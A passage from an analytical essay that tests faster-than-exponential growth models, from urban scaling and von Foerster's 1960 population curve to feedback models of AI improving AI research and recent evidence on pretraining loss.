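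In 2007, Bettencourt and colleagues used the history of New York to support the equation. The city's growth rate rose in a series of bursts, separated by brief slowdowns, and the bursts became shorter as the population increased. The researchers estimated a critical time for each burst and found that the formula fitted these times well with β = 1.09.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from New York alone, an exceptionally successful city. Waves of immigration could also produce alternating bursts and slowdowns. At β = 1.09, a hundredfold increase in population shortens the critical time by only about a third, which is a modest trend to detect across a few irregular episodes.

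Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*. They used satellite and census data to track cities in 99 countries, covering 94% of the world's population, from 1975 to 2025, and American cities from 1850 to 2020. Dirk Helbing co-authored both this paper and the 2007 paper.

Large cities grew faster in the early stages of urbanisation, but the advantage faded as a larger share of the population came to live in cities. Cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by 7.3% in less urbanised countries but only matched it in more urbanised ones. The United States and South Korea each went through both stages.

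The advantage is also usually smaller than in the example above, where a city ten times larger grows 2.5 percentage points faster per year. For the same difference in size, Musso and colleagues' slopes imply an advantage of about 0.3 points in the median country and about 2.3 in the country with the steepest slope. They define cities as continuous built-up or densely populated areas, which can separate a centre from its commuter suburbs. Using functional urban areas instead gave somewhat steeper slopes but did not substantially change the findings.

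Musso and colleagues do not present their work as a test of the singularity, and migration complicates using it as one. Large cities in a rural country can grow by drawing people from the countryside, but that supply shrinks as the country urbanises. Their growth advantage could then disappear while their residents remain more productive than people elsewhere. This would leave the scaling law intact but undermine the growth equation, which converts a city's surplus output directly into new residents and includes no limit on the supply of people.

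### The 1960 forecast for November 2026

World population offers a longer test of extrapolating faster-than-exponential growth. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

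The 1960 model used reasoning similar to West's. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains that it differed from the usual picture of exponential growth by accounting for human ingenuity. Unlike bacteria, people can invent ways to support a larger population, such as better farming and medicine. In the resulting curve, population is roughly inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

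For decades the curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *Yom ha-din she-lo higia* ("The doomsday that did not arrive"). Starting from about 3 billion people in 1960, it implied roughly 6 billion by late 1993, when the actual figure was about 5.6 billion. By mid-2010 it implied roughly 12 billion, but the actual figure was about 7 billion.

Von Foerster's forecast failed because birth rates fell. Food production and medicine kept improving, but people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the predicted date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to restrain population growth.

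West could describe smaller families as the kind of cultural change he has said might end the cycle. But they were not an innovation reset, because population growth did not speed up again. It slowed for half a century without the collapse West warns of. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and the population was growing at less than half the rate of the late 1960s.

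## What the criticisms mean for forecasts of AI-driven growth

Von Foerster's population curve failed because more output stopped leading to more people. In forecasts of AI-driven growth, software does the work of people. If AI systems can do research, better systems add to the research workforce whatever happens to birth rates. The equations behind these forecasts resemble West's, so some criticisms of his argument also apply to them.

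### West's argument and AI

West's argument does not depend on AI. He has usually judged major innovations against information technology. In 2011, according to the Santa Fe Institute, he told the Compass Summit conference that societies would eventually need "an information technology revolution or an industrial revolution every year". He was not talking about AI, though it might qualify as an innovation reset by this standard.

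The clearest account of how he treats AI comes from Sean Carroll (2024), a physicist who devoted an episode of his podcast Mindscape to ideas from a lecture that West gave at Johns Hopkins University early that year. Carroll had never worried much about a technological singularity. In the version that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made popular, AI designs ever smarter AI until growth becomes effectively infinite. Kurzweil plotted technological breakthroughs over time, and Carroll doubted that anyone could count them objectively. (Is every new iPhone a breakthrough?)

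West persuaded Carroll to take the idea seriously with data on how quickly people adopt new technologies. Carroll's example is ChatGPT, which spread faster than any similar technology before it. By Carroll's account, West said little about AI, and his argument did not depend on any view of what AI can do.

Adoption speeds are measured over time, so they avoid the problem of inferring growth from a comparison of cities, but they are still weak evidence for a singularity. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, which a huge number of people already had, and faster adoption does not show that output is growing faster than exponentially.

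The two physicists also expect different outcomes. West showed a graph of propane's heat capacity, which shoots up towards infinity at a phase transition, but he argued that societies can keep avoiding the singularity by innovating faster. Carroll is less sure that they can. He notes that ice does not cease to exist when it melts, and thinks society could likewise shift to a very different way of living within 50 to 100 years. He presents this as a possibility to consider and warns that extrapolation is "incredibly dangerous". He also points out that noisy data make it very hard to tell exponential growth from growth towards a singularity.

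### Models in which AI improves AI

The simplest model of AI research that feeds back on itself is

dA/dt = cA^p

A is a measure of AI capability, c sets the overall pace, and p determines how strongly the rate of progress depends on the capability already reached. As with β in West's growth equation, growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, exponential if p equals 1, and reaches a singularity if p is above 1. The singularity comes after 1/((p−1)g) years, where g is the initial annual growth rate of A. If g is 50%, that is 20 years for p = 1.1, 4 years for p = 1.5 and 2 years for p = 2.

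When maintenance uses negligible resources, West's growth equation becomes dN/dt ∝ N^β, where N is population. This has the same form as dA/dt ∝ A^p, and von Foerster's curve is the case p = 2. But measured values of β cannot be used as estimates of p, because p depends on how research works.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces p in recent models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

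dA/dt = sL^λA^(1−f)

In Jones's original setting, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and s is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number f reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. With a constant number of researchers, A must grow more slowly than exponentially.

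If AI does the research and A is its computational efficiency (the work it does per unit of computing power), then the research workforce L is computing power multiplied by A. Substituting this into Jones's equation, with computing power held constant, gives p = 1 + λ − f. A singularity requires λ to exceed f, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if λ is 0.6, p is 1.2 when f is 0.4 and 0.8 when f is 0.8.

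Urban data measure neither number. The exponent β compares what large and small cities produce in the same year, so it doesn't measure whether today's discoveries make later ones harder. The patent exponent isn't an estimate of λ either, because the American value of 1.27 is above Jones's maximum of 1, and a large city can draw inventors away from smaller ones, which the world as a whole cannot do.

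Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas.

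Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. The simulation takes this automation as given and does not predict when it will happen. They add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

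The economic loop also depends on how demand responds as AI becomes cheaper. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) focuses on the elasticity of demand for computation. If the elasticity is above 1, a fall in price raises total spending on computation, and AI could grow until it takes over the economy. If it is below 1, spending falls as the price does. For decades the elasticity has been close enough to 1 to keep information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. As with β, a small difference around 1 leads to very different futures. Quiggin finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others largely unaffected.

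### The time around the feedback loop

The equation dA/dt = cA^p treats feedback as continuous, but AI improves in steps, since developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. He proves that growth in such steps has a singularity only if capability rises without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds.

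Suppose each generation takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. The continuous version of this rule reaches a singularity at six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. In the fifth generation, A doubles almost 11 times, or about once every 17 days, even though the generation still takes six months. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to produce a singularity.

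A singularity remains possible if AI also shortens the loop. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so the model reaches a singularity after four years. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Chip factories and training runs need some minimum time.

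Ord's argument also weakens West's forecast, although he does not discuss cities. The 50-year estimate assumes that a person needs about 20 years to become productive, yet close to the singularity the growth equation implies that populations double in months and then days. A city can grow quickly by attracting adults from elsewhere, but the world's population cannot.

This objection has limited practical importance for AI. As Ord says, modellers generally expect their equations to stop matching reality before anything becomes infinite. A 3.3-million-fold increase in thirty months would be momentous even without a singularity, so his theorem is a better argument against a literal singularity than against extremely fast growth.

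### Rival curves and the choice of unit

The dispute over which curve best fits urban data applies almost unchanged to AI forecasts. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The growth rule is then dA/dt = kA ln A, which has no singularity and is essentially the rule that logarithmic scaling produces for cities. With a short, noisy record, it would be hard to distinguish this rule from a power law with p slightly above 1.

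AI forecasts also have the problem that intelligence has no natural unit comparable to people or dollars. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the odds that these programs beat a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. The same history gives p = 0 if A is the Elo rating and p = 1 if A is the odds. Models that use computational efficiency avoid this problem, but they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains in intelligence.

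How analysts group the data also matters, as city boundaries do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the best models improving about twice as fast from 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in November 2026 and found that the rate of improvement had about doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, with roughly steady progress before and after each change. Someone looking only at the whole industry could mistake two separate speed-ups for continuing acceleration.

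Other measures show no speed-up. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fitted an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

### What a measurement over time can show

AI companies can measure change directly by giving successive models the same test. One such test measures pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

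At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham on the analysis in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

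The series is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026. It follows one company on one test, so differences between companies cannot explain the change, but measurement problems might explain part of it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

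Even a perfectly measured break would not identify a singularity. A singularity requires the speed to keep rising, but two straight lines contain only one change of speed, and less than a year of data after the break is too little to establish continued acceleration. Loss also cannot fall below zero. To estimate p, a forecaster would have to know how a given fall in loss changes a model's ability to do research.

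Pretraining loss and capability are only loosely related. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (95% interval 35–75%).

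The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep progress accelerating.

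To measure feedback, researchers must separate the progress AI caused from other progress, just as urban researchers must separate the effect of city size from a rising baseline. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models, based on small-scale experiments covering 2019 to 2025, but neither figure shows how much AI contributed.

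More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. This supports the claim that AI already speeds up AI research, but does not show whether λ exceeds f.

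The weakness of the urban evidence does not count against the AI models, because λ and f would not change even if β were exactly 1 in every country. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Their case and the main objections to it both rest on what AI can do in research.

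Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, covers several of those objections. Some breakthroughs, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might miss them. A shortage of training data might also slow progress, though Davidson thinks it would not stop an intelligence explosion. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle these questions, and Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for publishing it.
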